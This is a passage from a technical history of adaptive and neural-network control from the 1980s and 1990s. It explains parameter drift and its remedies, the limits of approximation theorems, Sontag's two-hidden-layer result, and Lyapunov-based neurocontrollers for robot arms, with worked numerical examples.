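Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic introduced this leakage, which engineers call σ-modification after the symbol for its rate. Under the disturbance of 0.1, the gain now stops where d²/(k − 1)² = 0.001k, near k = 2.9 and far below 16.2, and x stays at about 0.054 indefinitely. In the Lyapunov argument, V may now rise close to the target but falls whenever the error or the parameters are large, so the guarantee is now ultimate boundedness.

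The leak causes a problem if the disturbance stops. The state x dies away, so only the leak still acts on k. After about 18 minutes the gain drops below 1 and the loop becomes unstable, but x is by then so close to zero that its growth is not visible at first. After about three quarters of an hour, when k has fallen to about 0.2, x becomes visible again and shoots up to roughly 0.8, fifteen times the error that the disturbance had caused. This pushes the gain back up, and the leak begins to lower it again.

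In this ideal calculation the bursts gradually shrink, and the loop comes to rest at k = 1 and x = 0.032. Without leakage the error would have gone to zero. A little noise makes the bursts milder because it keeps x from vanishing, which gives the learning rule an earlier signal.

### Other repairs

The alternatives differ in when they stop the gain from rising. All the figures below are for the same scalar loop, and those in the last column apply if the disturbance stops after the gain has settled.

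| Repair | Learning rule | k with d = 0.1 | Final x without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-modification | x² − 0.001k | 2.9 | 0.032 |
| Leakage only above k = 5 | x², minus 0.001k when k > 5 | 5 | 0 |
| e-modification | x² − 0.02\|x\|k | 2.8 | 0 |
| Dead zone | x² when \|x\| > 0.05, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Projection | x² until k = 10, then 0 | 10 | 0 |

*Robust Adaptive Control* (1984) introduced the switched version of leakage, which holds the parameters back only when they have drifted to large values. This removes the bursts, but the designer must now choose a threshold above the gain the plant needs and below the gain at which the neglected lags make the loop unstable.

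Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the controller keeps what it has learned when the error is small. But a system that starts near k = 1 and x = 0.02 still settles there instead of bringing x to zero.

A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it, but the designer has to know how large disturbances get. With the threshold at 0.05, a disturbance of 0.5 raises the gain to 11, which is still safe, and one of 0.8 raises it to 17. On more complicated plants, the theorem also guarantees only that the error ends up near the dead zone.

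Projection confines the parameters to a set chosen in advance, so it can stop a rapid rise in the gain that leakage and dead zones can't. If the plant starts at x = 20, the unmodified rule takes k past 16.2 in less than 0.05 seconds. A leak of 0.1% per second is too slow to prevent this, but a cap at 10 does. The stability results that Annaswamy and Fradkov cite for adaptive controllers with unmodelled dynamics mostly use projection. But a cap of 10 is right only if the designer knows in advance that the plant never needs a gain above 10.

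A different kind of repair is to slow the adaptation. In the drift example, making the learning a hundred times slower stretches 32 hours to about 135 days, which may be longer than the controller runs between inspections. But slow learning doesn't stop drift, and it suits only a plant that is already stable. Kokotovic and colleagues say their theory is for following gradual changes in a stable plant, not for stabilising an unstable one. In the scalar loop with g = 0.01, x grew tenfold before the gain caught up.

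Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the added terms have a parallel in machine learning, called regularisation. Neurocontrol researchers later put the same terms into the training rules for network weights.

### A model is good only for some controllers

An engineer can avoid continuous learning by running the plant under a safe controller, fitting a model to the data, designing a better controller for the model, installing it, and repeating. Each controller stays fixed until the next redesign. This iterative identification and redesign attracted much work from the late 1980s on. The new controller can be much worse than the old one even though the model fits the data well. Anderson therefore counts the method among the instructive failures, although it looks safer than letting the gain change gradually.

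If the plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) and the model is 1/(s + 1), their responses to the same step input never differ by more than 8% of the final value. They still agree well when the loop is closed with a gain of 1. The model's response then decays at a rate of 2 per second, and the slowest part of the real loop's response decays at 2.3.

Suppose an engineer who trusts the model sets the gain to 100 to get a faster response. The model predicts a smooth rise that takes about 0.04 seconds, but the real loop overshoots by 58% and rings for more than half a second. If the plant had another lag of 0.1 seconds, any gain above about 24 would make the loop unstable.

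Conversely, plants that behave very differently without control can behave almost identically under feedback. Given a constant input, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles while that of 1/s grows forever, but at a gain of 100 their closed loops are almost identical. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on which controller will use it. Data gathered under a gentle controller contain little information about the fast dynamics that an aggressive controller will excite.

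The remedy is to change the controller a little at a time, and there is a way to calculate how much is safe. Let P be the unknown plant, and suppose that the loop is stable at gain k. The ratio P/(1 + kP) describes how the running loop responds to an added input, and engineers can measure it without any model of P. A change of gain δ keeps the loop stable if

|δ| × (largest size of P/(1 + kP) over all frequencies) < 1.

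The largest size in this example is 0.5 at k = 1, so any change smaller than 2 is safe. The limit rises to 4 at k = 3 and to nearly 8 at k = 7. The jump from k = 1 to k = 100 fails the test because it is about 50 times the limit at k = 1.

Small steps also give early warning that the model is wrong. At a gain of 5, the real loop overshoots by about 4%, which the one-lag model cannot do. The engineer learns about the missing lag from this harmless overshoot and can refit the model before going further.

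The same reasoning applies to a supervisor that switches among controllers prepared in advance. Such a supervisor typically runs one model per controller and selects the controller whose model has recently predicted best. But the predictions describe the plant under the present controller, so the selected controller may still destabilise it. A safe supervisor switches only when the current data show that the new controller won't do so, then waits for the effects of the switch to die down before switching again, because rapid switching can itself destabilise a loop.

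### Proofs for almost any plant

While some theorists were adding precautions, others were removing assumptions. Every proof of 1980 needed the sign of the plant's gain. In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller can do without it. One version for the scalar plant is

u = k² cos(k) x, with dk/dt = x².

As k rises, the feedback alternates between positive and negative with growing strength. One sign is right for the plant, and eventually a swing in that direction is strong enough to bring x to zero, where k stops rising.

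The proof is sound, and for this plant one can calculate the whole run. From x = 1 and k = 0, the state peaks at 2.3 if the actuator is wired correctly. If it is wired backwards, which sent x to infinity under the simple rule, the state climbs to 7.1 in about one second and then returns to zero. The effective gain at the end is 37, more than twice what the two 0.1-second lags would allow.

The constant disturbance of 0.1 does worse damage, even without lags. On the correctly wired plant, k rises slowly from 2.8, as in the drift example, and after about 3.7 hours it is high enough that the feedback becomes too weak and then takes the wrong sign. The state jumps to about 13 before the feedback switches back to the right sign and brings it down. Because k never falls, each later burst is bigger.

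Bengt Mårtensson went further in 1985 and showed that an unknown linear plant can be stabilised knowing only the order of some linear controller that would stabilise it. His adaptive controller sweeps through a list that comes arbitrarily close to every linear controller of that order, and it moves more slowly as the accumulated error grows. Eventually it spends long enough near a stabilising one for the error to die out, and the search stops.

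The search also tries bad controllers before it finds a good one. Suppose that the deviation grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second under a wrong controller, and that the search spends 20 seconds on wrong controllers. The deviation is then 485 million times its starting size. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees eventual convergence without limiting how large the deviation gets first. Annaswamy and Fradkov list poor robustness, caused by intrinsically high gains, among the drawbacks of such extensions. These results established mathematically how little prior information is needed to stabilise a plant eventually, but an engineer would need much more to control an actual plant.

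## 1988 to 1992: neural networks are put into the control loop

By 1988 adaptive control theorists had repaired many of their proofs for linear plants, but they had few results for nonlinear ones. Neural network researchers could fit nonlinear functions to examples by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to calculate how the error changes with each weight, layer by layer from the output backwards. But these researchers had no theory of how a fitted function would behave in a feedback loop.

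In October 1988 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a workshop at the University of New Hampshire that brought together neural network researchers, control theorists and robotics researchers. Werbos (1999), in *Neurocontrollers*, credits this workshop with introducing the word "neurocontrol". Before then, some neural network researchers had claimed that networks could solve problems beyond the reach of mere mathematics, and some control theorists had regarded everyone who used networks as a black magician. The workshop showed that the main neurocontrol designs were special cases of learning designs that control theory already had. Werbos compares such a design to a circuit board with empty sockets, into which most people plug a neural network, although other adjustable functions fit too.

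The learning rules of adaptive control and neural networks were also closely related. In *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) match the 1980s repairs to adaptive control with standard machine learning techniques. For example, the dead zone corresponds to stopping training early, and projection corresponds directly to projected gradient descent.

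The workshop led to a book, *Neural Networks for Control* (1990), edited by Miller, a professor at New Hampshire; Sutton, a researcher at GTE Laboratories; and Werbos, the NSF's programme director for neuroengineering. The book put special emphasis on controllers that learn from reward, and theorists took up the stability of these controllers later in the decade. It also included an appendix of seven benchmark control problems. The NSF also funded Kumpati Narendra's work at Yale, as did Sandia National Laboratories, and the US Air Force funded Eduardo Sontag's work at Rutgers.

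Control engineers had to control more complex plants, to stricter requirements and with less advance knowledge, so they were interested in neural networks. Antsaklis (1990) gives these reasons in *Neural Networks for Control Systems* and adds that "the jury is still out" on the best uses of networks. The article introduces eleven papers from a special issue that Antsaklis edited, and acknowledges that the issue left out complete proofs. Two papers reported real-time experiments. In one, a network held the pitch of an underwater robot as simulations had predicted, but computing its output on a single processor could delay the control action unacceptably. Sontag reports in *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems* that the lack of theoretical foundations came up repeatedly at a workshop of Air Force contractors in October 1990.

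### Three ways to use a network

A neuron in these networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function such as tanh. The layers of neurons between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

The simplest use of a network is to model the plant. The network takes the plant's recent inputs and outputs and predicts the next output, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. This is ordinary function fitting, because the plant's measured output is the correct target at every step.

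A controller network is harder to train because, as the editorial *Neural Networks in Control Systems* points out, its desired output isn't readily available. An engineer may know where a robot arm should be but not which torques would bring it there.

One way around this is to learn an inverse model. The engineer applies varied inputs to the plant, records what it does, and trains a network to compute each input from the plant's state and next output. To control the plant, the engineer gives the network the desired output in place of the recorded one. The method fails when several inputs have the same effect. If the plant is y = u², inputs of 1 and −1 both give an output of 1. A network that minimises squared error learns their average, 0, which gives an output of 0. Robot arms have this problem too, because a hand can often reach the same point with the elbow up or down.

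The other way is to backpropagate the error through a learned plant model. If y* is the desired output and w is a weight in the controller, the chain rule gives

d/dw ½(y − y*)² = (y − y*) × ∂y/∂u × ∂u/∂w.

The engineer can measure y − y*, and backpropagation through the controller gives ∂u/∂w. The middle factor, ∂y/∂u, is the effect of the plant's input on its output, which is unknown. The engineer therefore trains a model of the plant first, freezes it, and uses the model's ∂y/∂u instead. Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow used this method to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. One network learned to emulate the truck, and a second learned to steer the emulator before it was used to steer the simulated truck. The error was measured only at the final position, so it had to be backpropagated through a chain of copies of both networks, with one pair for each step of the manoeuvre.

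This method avoids the averaging problem because it searches for one input that works. But it depends on the model's slope, and training fits only the model's outputs. Suppose the real plant is y = u and the model has learned u + 0.01 sin 200u. The model's error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 2 cos 200u, which is negative for a third of all inputs, and there the controller's weights move the wrong way. The theorems of 1980 had required the designer to know the sign of the plant's gain, whereas this method relies on the learned model's slope having the correct sign everywhere.

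The rule is gradient descent on squared error, like the MIT rule of 1958. Narendra and his student Kannan Parthasarathy traced their own version to the sensitivity models of the early 1960s. Neurocontrol thus began with the kind of learning rule that adaptive control had used before Parks derived rules from Lyapunov functions.

### Narendra and Parthasarathy's simulations

Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, sorted nonlinear plants into four classes. In each, the next output depends on a fixed number of past outputs and inputs:

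| Class | Effect of past outputs | Effect of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| I | linear | unknown function g |
| II | unknown function f | linear |
| III | unknown function f | unknown function g, added to f |
| IV | one unknown function of outputs and inputs together | as left |

Class IV contains the others but is the hardest to analyse. Class II suits control best because the controller can solve for the input by simple algebra.

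One class I plant was y(k+1) = 0.8y(k) + f[u(k)], with f(u) = (u − 0.8)u(u + 0.5). The model included the known factor 0.8 and used a network in place of f. The network had 261 weights, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. After 50,000 time steps with a sinusoidal input, it matched f closely for inputs between −1 and 1. The network could be used without knowing that f was a cubic, though an engineer who did know would have needed only four coefficients.

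For control, the most informative example is the class II plant

y(k+1) = 5y(k)y(k−1)/(1 + y(k)² + y(k−1)² + y(k−2)²) + u(k) + 0.8u(k−1).

A network N learned the fraction, and the learning rule also estimated the two input coefficients, 1 and 0.8. The controller then chose u(k) to cancel N and the old input, and to add the terms of a stable linear reference model. If the coefficients are right, the tracking error follows

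e(k+1) = 0.32e(k) + 0.64e(k−1) − 0.5e(k−2) + (fraction − N),

so it dies out if N is exact. After 50,000 steps of training on random inputs, the coefficient estimates were 1.005 and 0.8023, and the plant followed the model well.

When learning and control started together, the estimates settled at 4.71 and 3.59, yet the tracking error still fell to nearly zero after about 9,900 steps. As in linear adaptive control, a command with too little variety left the parameter estimates wrong but did not prevent accurate tracking.

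The fraction in this plant never exceeds 2.5 in size, and the output of a network of S-shaped neurons is also bounded. With the right coefficients, the tracking error would therefore stay bounded for any fixed weights, including random ones. The simulation shows that learning improved the tracking, but it is weak evidence about plants whose nonlinearity grows with the state.

Narendra and Parthasarathy also reported failures. On another class II plant, control worked from the start when the weights changed at every step, but the output grew without bound when they changed only every ten steps. In a variant of the plant above, with the coefficient 0.8 changed to 1.1, the tracking error went towards zero while the input grew without limit, because u(k) + 1.1u(k−1) can be zero while u alternates in sign and grows by 10% a step. After 60 steps such an input is about 300 times its original size.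 This is the unstable zero of linear theory, and a neural network does not remove it.

They listed the assumptions they had made without proof. The plant's output had to stay bounded for every permitted input, its zeros had to be stable, and each input had to affect the next output. Any inverse the controller used had to exist. The unknown functions had to belong to the class the chosen network could produce, and some controller had to exist that made the plant match the reference model. They wrote that few methods existed for checking such assumptions on nonlinear plants. They also warned that gradient rules can become unstable if the learning step is too large, and said that work on stable rules was in progress.

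Their model could have a small training error and still diverge from the plant when run on its own predictions. During training, it predicted each output from the plant's measured past outputs, which keeps all the signals bounded. Afterwards they ran it on its own predictions, and they expected no serious consequences if the training error had become small. Suppose the plant is y(k+1) = 0.99y(k) and the model has learned 1.01y(k). Each one-step prediction is about 2% off, but after 500 steps on its own predictions, the model's output has grown 145-fold, while the plant's has shrunk to less than 1% of its starting value.

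In 1999, Lewis and colleagues complained that early neurocontrol papers offered only controller structures, standard weight-tuning methods and good simulations. That describes the 1990 paper accurately as far as proofs go. They wanted researchers to study the network's internal stability, robustness and passivity (roughly, whether it can put out more energy than it takes in) before drawing conclusions about the control loop. The complaint is too harsh if it implies that everyone overlooked the problem, since Narendra and Parthasarathy asked for the missing theory and Antsaklis called for mathematical rigour in the same year.

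### What the approximation theorems promise

The usual mathematical argument for neurocontrol rested on theorems that George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published in 1989. They proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network N with one hidden layer satisfies |f(x) − N(x)| < ε at every point x of K.

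An error bound that holds at every point is valuable to a control designer. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u, and a network is within 0.1 of the good controller u = −2x everywhere between x = −1 and x = 1. The loop is then dx/dt = −x plus an error of at most 0.1. From any start in that interval, the state eventually stays within about 0.1 of zero, so the loop has an ultimate bound.

But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't give the number of neurons a particular plant needs, ensure that training will find the weights, or cover states outside K. It also doesn't bound the error in the network's slope. If the network's error in this example is 0.1 sin 20x, the loop pushes the state away from zero until it settles near 0.095 or −0.095. *Semiglobal optimal feedback stabilization of autonomous systems via deep neural network approximation* (2020) therefore relies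 on a stronger theorem, in which the network approximates both the value and the slope of the control law.

Approximation theorems can also hold for very small networks. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron in the hidden layer can approximate any univariate function* (2016) proves this for continuous functions on a bounded interval, using a specially constructed neuron. An engineer would not conclude from this proof that one neuron is enough for a controller with one input.

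Karl Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials have the same approximation property, as Narendra and Parthasarathy recalled. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer neural networks to polynomials, and the case for networks has to rest on how many parameters they need and how well they train.

Most importantly, the theorems assume that there is a function worth approximating. *Neural Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (1995) notes that even when the engineer knows a nonlinear plant exactly, there is no general way to choose a controller that stabilises it. The stability proofs that followed nevertheless relied on approximation, and according to *Neural Networks Compensation of Systems with Multi-segment Piecewise Linear Nonlinearities* (2021), such proofs still almost always do.

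### Sontag: one hidden layer is not enough

Most experimenters around 1990 used one hidden layer because the approximation theorems seemed to imply that one was enough. Sontag (1992) called this intuition incorrect in *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*. The paper separates direct problems, where the network approximates a given continuous function, from inverse problems, where the network must find an input that produces a required result. The theorems cover only direct problems.

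A simple pointing task shows the difficulty. A turntable must aim at a target anywhere in a ring around it, using an angle that a network computes from the target's coordinates. As the target travels once around the ring, the correct angle rises by 360 degrees. The network's output must return to its starting value when the target returns to its starting point, so it has to jump down by a full turn somewhere on the way.

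Smooth neurons cannot produce a jump, but a threshold neuron can because it outputs 0 on one side of a line and 1 on the other. With one hidden layer, each neuron adds the same step along its whole line. A target that circles the ring and crosses the line must cross back, and the two steps cancel. Splitting the jump into many small steps doesn't help, because the turntable would point the wrong way between them. So no number of neurons in a single hidden layer can solve the task.

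A neuron in a second hidden layer can respond only when the target is on the correct side of two lines at once. Such neurons divide the ring into narrow sectors, and the output layer assigns each sector its own angle.

Stabilisation can be an inverse problem of this kind. In each state, the controller must pick one of the inputs that lead towards the target, and for some plants no such choice varies continuously with the state. Sontag's theorem assumes a smooth plant that moves in discrete steps, that some sequence of inputs brings it to its target from every state, and that linear feedback stabilises it close to the target. For every such plant and every bounded region, some network with two hidden layers of threshold neurons stabilises the plant from all starting states in the region. For some of these plants and regions, no network with one hidden layer does, even with tanh neurons.

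In the conference version of *Feedback Stabilization Using Two-Hidden-Layer Nets*, Sontag (1991) stated that the aim was to find the limits of network architectures, not to offer a practical technique. Later designers seem to have made little use of the result. The 2021 paper on piecewise linear nonlinearities uses one hidden layer. The 2020 paper on optimal feedback allows many layers, but it assumes the control law is smooth enough for a network to approximate both the law and its slope. Neither paper contradicts Sontag, because both start from a smooth function, which makes the problem a direct one.

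Networks now have many layers for other reasons, so the shortage of layers is no longer a problem. The need for a jump still is, because a network of continuous neurons computes a continuous function at any depth. In the pointing task, the network can make the transition very steep, but it will always point the wrong way for a thin band of target positions.

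## 1991 to 1999: training rules derived from stability proofs

In 1966, Parks had replaced the MIT rule by choosing a Lyapunov function first and deriving the learning rule from it. Neurocontrol researchers took the same step 25 years later. Robert Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine at MIT were among the first, and they explained their reasons in *Stable adaptive neural network controller* (1993), a patent they had applied for in June 1991. They wrote that gradient rules had seemed to work in simulations and laboratories but failed on real plants, where unmodelled effects mattered greatly. Backpropagation was essentially another gradient rule, so they expected the same trouble from it. They also complained that earlier designers had ignored what a network does when the plant leaves the range it was designed for.

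### Sanner and Slotine's two controllers

Sanner and Slotine (1992), in *Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control*, treat plants such as

d²x/dt² + f(x, dx/dt) = u,

where f is unknown. A controller that knew f could add it to its output and cancel it, so the network has to learn f while the plant runs. Its neurons sit on a regular grid of positions and velocities. Each one outputs a Gaussian bump centred on its own grid point, and the network adds up the bumps, each multiplied by a weight. Only these weights learn.

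The approximation theorems of 1989 did not specify how many neurons a network needed, but Sanner and Slotine derived a number from sampling theory. Regular samples are enough to reconstruct a sound if they are close enough together for its highest frequency. The same holds for f, with position and velocity in place of time. The spacing of the grid depends on how sharply f varies. The number of grid points then depends on the size of the approximation region, the bounded set of states in which the network must be accurate. In their simulation, the region ran from −0.5 to 1.5 in position and from −3 to 3 in velocity. With a spacing of about 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 on every side, the grid had 31 by 71 points, or 2,201 neurons.

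For the learning rule, let s be the rate of change of the tracking error plus a constant times the error itself. Write ĉᵢ for the current weight of neuron i, cᵢ for the weight it should have, and φᵢ for its output. With a feedback term −ks in the controller, the loop obeys

ds/dt = −ks + Σ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ)φᵢ + δ,

where δ is the error that even the right weights would leave, at most ε in size. Now try V = s²/2 + Σ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²/(2g). The sum in the loop equation puts a term of unknown sign into dV/dt, and the rule dĉᵢ/dt = −g s φᵢ removes it. What remains is −ks² + sδ, which is negative whenever |s| exceeds ε/k. Below that size a dead zone stops the learning.

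All of this holds only inside the region. Outside the grid the bumps fade to zero, and if f changes sign just beyond the edge, the network's output can push the plant the wrong way. Early in learning, when the weights are still poor, the tracking error may carry the plant outside the region. Sanner and Slotine therefore added a "sliding" controller, which does not learn and pushes the plant back towards the desired path with a force larger than the maximum of |f|. It needs only an upper limit on |f|, which was 20 in the simulation. Across a thin band at the edge of the region, the design gradually shifts control from the network to the sliding controller, and it switches learning off outside. The combined loop is stable from every starting state, which the network alone could not have achieved.

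In the simulation, adding the network cut the worst tracking error in the first five seconds to a tenth of the error with the fixed terms alone, and the advantage kept growing. This test favored the network, because the simulated f satisfied the smoothness assumption exactly. On a second plant, whose response to the input also varied with the state, the initial improvement was threefold. Sanner and Slotine also acknowledged the problem that Rohrs had raised. The network can compensate only for dynamics in the measured states. A very narrow dead zone makes the sliding controller abrupt enough to excite the fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so the designer has to give up some accuracy to avoid this.

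### The robot controller of Lewis and colleagues

Lewis and colleagues wanted a controller for any rigid robot arm that would need no model of the arm and no training beforehand. One joint with a constant moment of inertia M is enough to show the derivation. It obeys

M d²q/dt² + h(q, dq/dt) + d = τ,

where q is the joint's angle, τ the motor torque, h gravity and friction, and d a disturbance. The tracking error e is the desired angle q* minus q, and the filtered error is

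r = de/dt + Λe,

with Λ a positive number. If |r| stays below some B, then |e| ends up no larger than B/Λ, so it is enough to control r. Substituting gives

M dr/dt = f + d − τ, where f = M(d²q*/dt² + Λ de/dt) + h.

Everything the designer does not know about the joint is now in f. Let φ be the list of neuron outputs, Ŵ the current weights and W the ideal ones, so that f = Wᵀφ + ε inside the approximation region. The neurons themselves are fixed, which makes the network linear in its weights. The controller applies the torque

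τ = Ŵᵀφ + Kr,

so the network cancels what it can of f while Kr supplies ordinary feedback. Writing W̃ for W − Ŵ,

M dr/dt = −Kr + W̃ᵀφ + ε + d.

As the Lyapunov function take V = Mr²/2 + |W̃|²/(2g). The rule dŴ/dt = gφr cancels the term with W̃ᵀφ and leaves

dV/dt = −Kr² + r(ε + d).

The inertia of an arm with several joints changes with its posture, which adds another term to dV/dt. The Coriolis and centripetal forces exactly cancel this term because they do no work, so the controller does not require values for the arm's masses or lengths.

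The rule dŴ/dt = gφr is backpropagation for a network with one layer of weights, with r in place of the output error. It avoids the difficulty Narendra and Parthasarathy's generation had with the slope of a learned plant model, because a motor torque pushes its joint in a known direction. If the network is exact and nothing disturbs the arm, r goes to zero.

### How plain backpropagation lets the weights grow

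With a disturbance, V may rise whenever |r| is below (εN + dB)/K, where εN and dB are the largest values of |ε| and |d|. The weight error W̃ does not appear in dV/dt, so the proof does not rule out its growth.

A weight can grow for ever. Suppose that the joint, with no gravity or friction, has to hold still against a constant torque of 1, and that the network is a single neuron with output tanh r, which is close to r for small errors. The rule becomes dŵ/dt = gr², as in the earlier scalar example, and the joint settles at r = 1/(K + ŵ). With K = 20 and g = 50, the weight reaches 62 after an hour and about 215 after a day, while the error falls from 0.05 to 0.004. This is the parameter drift of the 1980s, which Lewis and colleagues note was called "weight overtraining" in the neural network literature.

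Persistent excitation of φ would keep the weights bounded, but a designer can seldom guarantee it for a robot with work to do. Lewis and colleagues instead added the leakage term of Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification:

dŴ/dt = gφr − cg|r|Ŵ.

In the one-neuron example with c = 0.1, the weight now stops at 0.49. The error stays at 0.049, hardly better than the 0.05 that feedback alone gives.

In general the leak adds c|r|W̃ᵀ(W − W̃) to dV/dt. If WB is an upper limit on |W|, then

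dV/dt ≤ −|r| [K|r| + c|W̃|(|W̃| − WB) − εN − dB].

Completing the square turns the middle term into c(|W̃| − WB/2)² − cWB²/4. The bracket is therefore positive, and V falls, whenever

|r| > (cWB²/4 + εN + dB)/K.

Large weight errors make the bracket positive too, because |W̃| now appears squared. V falls if

|W̃| > WB/2 + √(WB²/4 + (εN + dB)/c)

and r is not zero. These two limits are what the theorem offers in place of convergence to zero.

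Lewis and colleagues call the first limit a practical bound on the tracking error and say that any excursions beyond it will be very small. The Lyapunov argument doesn't show this. V is a sum, and the loop can turn weight error into tracking error without V rising, as the slow learner with g = 0.01 did in the scalar example. Starting from zero weights and no error, all one can conclude is that |r| never exceeds the limit on |W̃| divided by √(gM). The table takes εN + dB = 1, g = 50 and M = 1:

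| WB | c | K | Practical bound on \|r\| | Limit on \|W̃\| | Strict bound on \|r\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.175 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 20 | 3.2 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 363 | 0.175 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.053 | 128 | 18 |

The book advises designers to raise K for accuracy, and it describes c as setting a trade-off between tracking error and weight error. Raising K and weakening the leak both improve the practical bound. Only faster learning lowers the strict bound, which raising K does not improve and weakening the leak makes much worse.

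### Weights inside the neurons

A network that is linear in its weights needs well-chosen neurons from the start. Most people who used neural networks in the 1990s trained the first layer as well, and then some of the weights sit inside the S-shaped functions, where the cancellation no longer works. Lewis and colleagues handled this with a Taylor expansion. For one neuron with ideal inner weight a and current weight â,

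tanh(ax) = tanh(âx) + tanh′(âx)(a − â)x + remainder.

The middle term is linear in the weight error, so a learning rule can cancel it as before. They treat the remainder as one more disturbance. It need not be small. For example, if x = 1, a = 3 and â = 0, the linear term is 3 but the true value is 0.995, so the remainder is about −2. But S-shaped functions have bounded values and slopes, so the remainder grows no faster than the weight error times the size of the input.

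The resulting learning rules combine backpropagation and a leak in both layers with one correction term that ordinary backpropagation lacks. The torque gets an extra feedback term whose gain rises with the size of the weights, because part of the remainder grows with r. Lewis and colleagues proved that plain backpropagation works here too if there is no disturbance, no approximation error and no remainder, and remarked that the last condition amounts to assuming that f is linear. The general theorem again gives ultimate boundedness. Its error bound contains a term of the form c(ZB + C/c)²/4, where ZB limits the ideal weights of both layers and C is a constant that grows with ZB. A designer could shrink the corresponding one-layer term by choosing a small c, but the two-layer term is at least C·ZB for any c.

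The book recommends starting both layers at zero, so that the controller begins as pure feedback and the network's contribution grows as it learns. This is fine for stability but poor for learning, because hidden neurons that start out identical and learn at the same speed always receive identical updates, so ten of them are no more useful than one. Random inner weights with zero outer weights would also start the controller as pure feedback. The theorem covers both cases because it limits the damage a network can do but does not address how much it learns.

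Other groups proved similar theorems using other fixes from the 1980s. Marios Polycarpou and Petros Ioannou kept the weights bounded by projection in 1991. Fu-Chuang Chen and Hassan Khalil used a dead zone for plants in discrete time, but their theorem holds only if the initial weights are close to the correct ones. Lewis and colleagues considered such a requirement very hard to meet. They saw a main advantage of their own method in its feedback loop, which controls the arm while the network is still untrained.

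### The two-link arm

Lewis and colleagues tested the controller with fixed neurons on a simulated arm with two links, each one metre long, which had to swing its joints along sin t and cos t. They used K = 20, Λ = 5, a learning speed of 50 and, with the leak, c = 0.1. All weights started at zero. They compared four controllers:

| Controller | What it needs to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive control | the exact form of the arm's equations | very bad if any part of the form is missing |
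| Feedback Kr alone | nothing about the arm | bounded but clearly larger errors |
| Network, plain backpropagation | nothing about the arm | fair tracking, large weights |
| Network with the leak | nothing about the arm | much better tracking, smaller weights |

The comparison with feedback alone is the useful one because it shows that the network contributed something, which the theorem could not have shown. The weights under plain backpropagation seemed to stay bounded during the run, but, as the drift example shows, a short run is no evidence about a long one. The test was also limited to a perfectly rigid arm following a single smooth motion. Later chapters of the book cover flexible links and motor dynamics, using separate designs that include these effects in the model.

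### What the designer has to know in advance

The theorem requires a known limit, WB, on the ideal weights. Lewis and colleagues correctly say that the ideal weights are bounded in every practical situation, but the value of that bound may be unknown. It can also be large even for a simple function. For example, two neurons with outputs tanh(x + 0.01) and tanh(x − 0.01) need weights of 50 and −50 to make a smooth bump of height 1, so WB is at least 71 and the practical bound on the error comes to 6.3. If f is that bump, feedback without the network guarantees an error of at most (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so switching learning on makes the proved guarantee 63 times worse.

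The arm would not necessarily track worse, because bounds of this kind are pessimistic, and the network with the leak did well in the simulation. But the theorem doesn't justify adding a network, because it doesn't show that learning reduces the error below what feedback alone would give.

*Adaptive bounding techniques for stable neural control systems* (1995) relaxes the need for known limits by having the controller adapt its bounds as well. The method still assumes a certain form for the approximation error and the higher-order terms. It again guarantees ultimate boundedness, for starting states within a region that the designer can make as large as desired.

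A known approximation error is no easier to obtain. Lewis and colleagues call the number of hidden neurons needed in a general two-layer network an open problem. They advise simulating the controller with more and more neurons until performance stops improving, and they found that ten were enough for the two-link arm. This method is sensible, but it doesn't produce a value for εN. It also requires a reliable simulation of the arm, and a designer who has one already knows a good deal about f.

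The arm must start inside the approximation region, which has to be much larger than the region the desired motion covers. In the two-link example, the network's input has ten components: the errors, their rates of change, and the desired positions, velocities and accelerations. The components describing the desired motion stay at a distance of 1.73 from zero. The arm starts at rest with one joint a radian from its target, which makes |r| about 5.1. By the theorem's formula, the network must then approximate f well out to a distance of 19. A ten-dimensional ball of that radius has about 26 billion times the volume of the ball of radius 1.73 that just contains the desired motion. Lewis and colleagues say that nobody needs to calculate these constants, and that the condition simply means the network should be large enough.

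Starting inside the region isn't sufficient either. The book's proof assumes that the state then stays inside, but it shows only that V falls when r is large. The strict bounds in the table show how far r can rise in the meantime. French, Szepesvari and Rogers (1997), in *Uncertainty, Performance, and Model Dependency in Approximate Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, state the missing condition for a related class of plants: the region must contain every state that V permits, taking the initial weight error into account. A designer who knows roughly how large f can be can meet this condition by making the controller learn fast enough. But fast learning had left adaptive controllers in the 1980s vulnerable to unmodelled dynamics, and Sanner and Slotine warned that it can put high frequencies into the control signal.

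Finally, most of the stability comes from the feedback term Kr, which controls the arm before the network has learned anything. According to the book, a large enough K makes the error as small as desired. This is correct in the model, but suppose the motor responds through two unmodelled lags of 0.02 seconds each. For a joint with M = 1, no friction or gravity, Λ = 5 and the network switched off, the loop becomes unstable at K = 80, well below the K = 363 required in the table to bring the practical bound for WB = 50 back to 0.175.

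### Good tracking with the wrong weights

None of these theorems guarantees that the network learns f. Lewis and colleagues state that the weights need not approach the ideal ones, and they consider this unimportant as long as the weights stay bounded. They are right for an arm that keeps learning and keeps its feedback loop, and the same is true in linear adaptive control.

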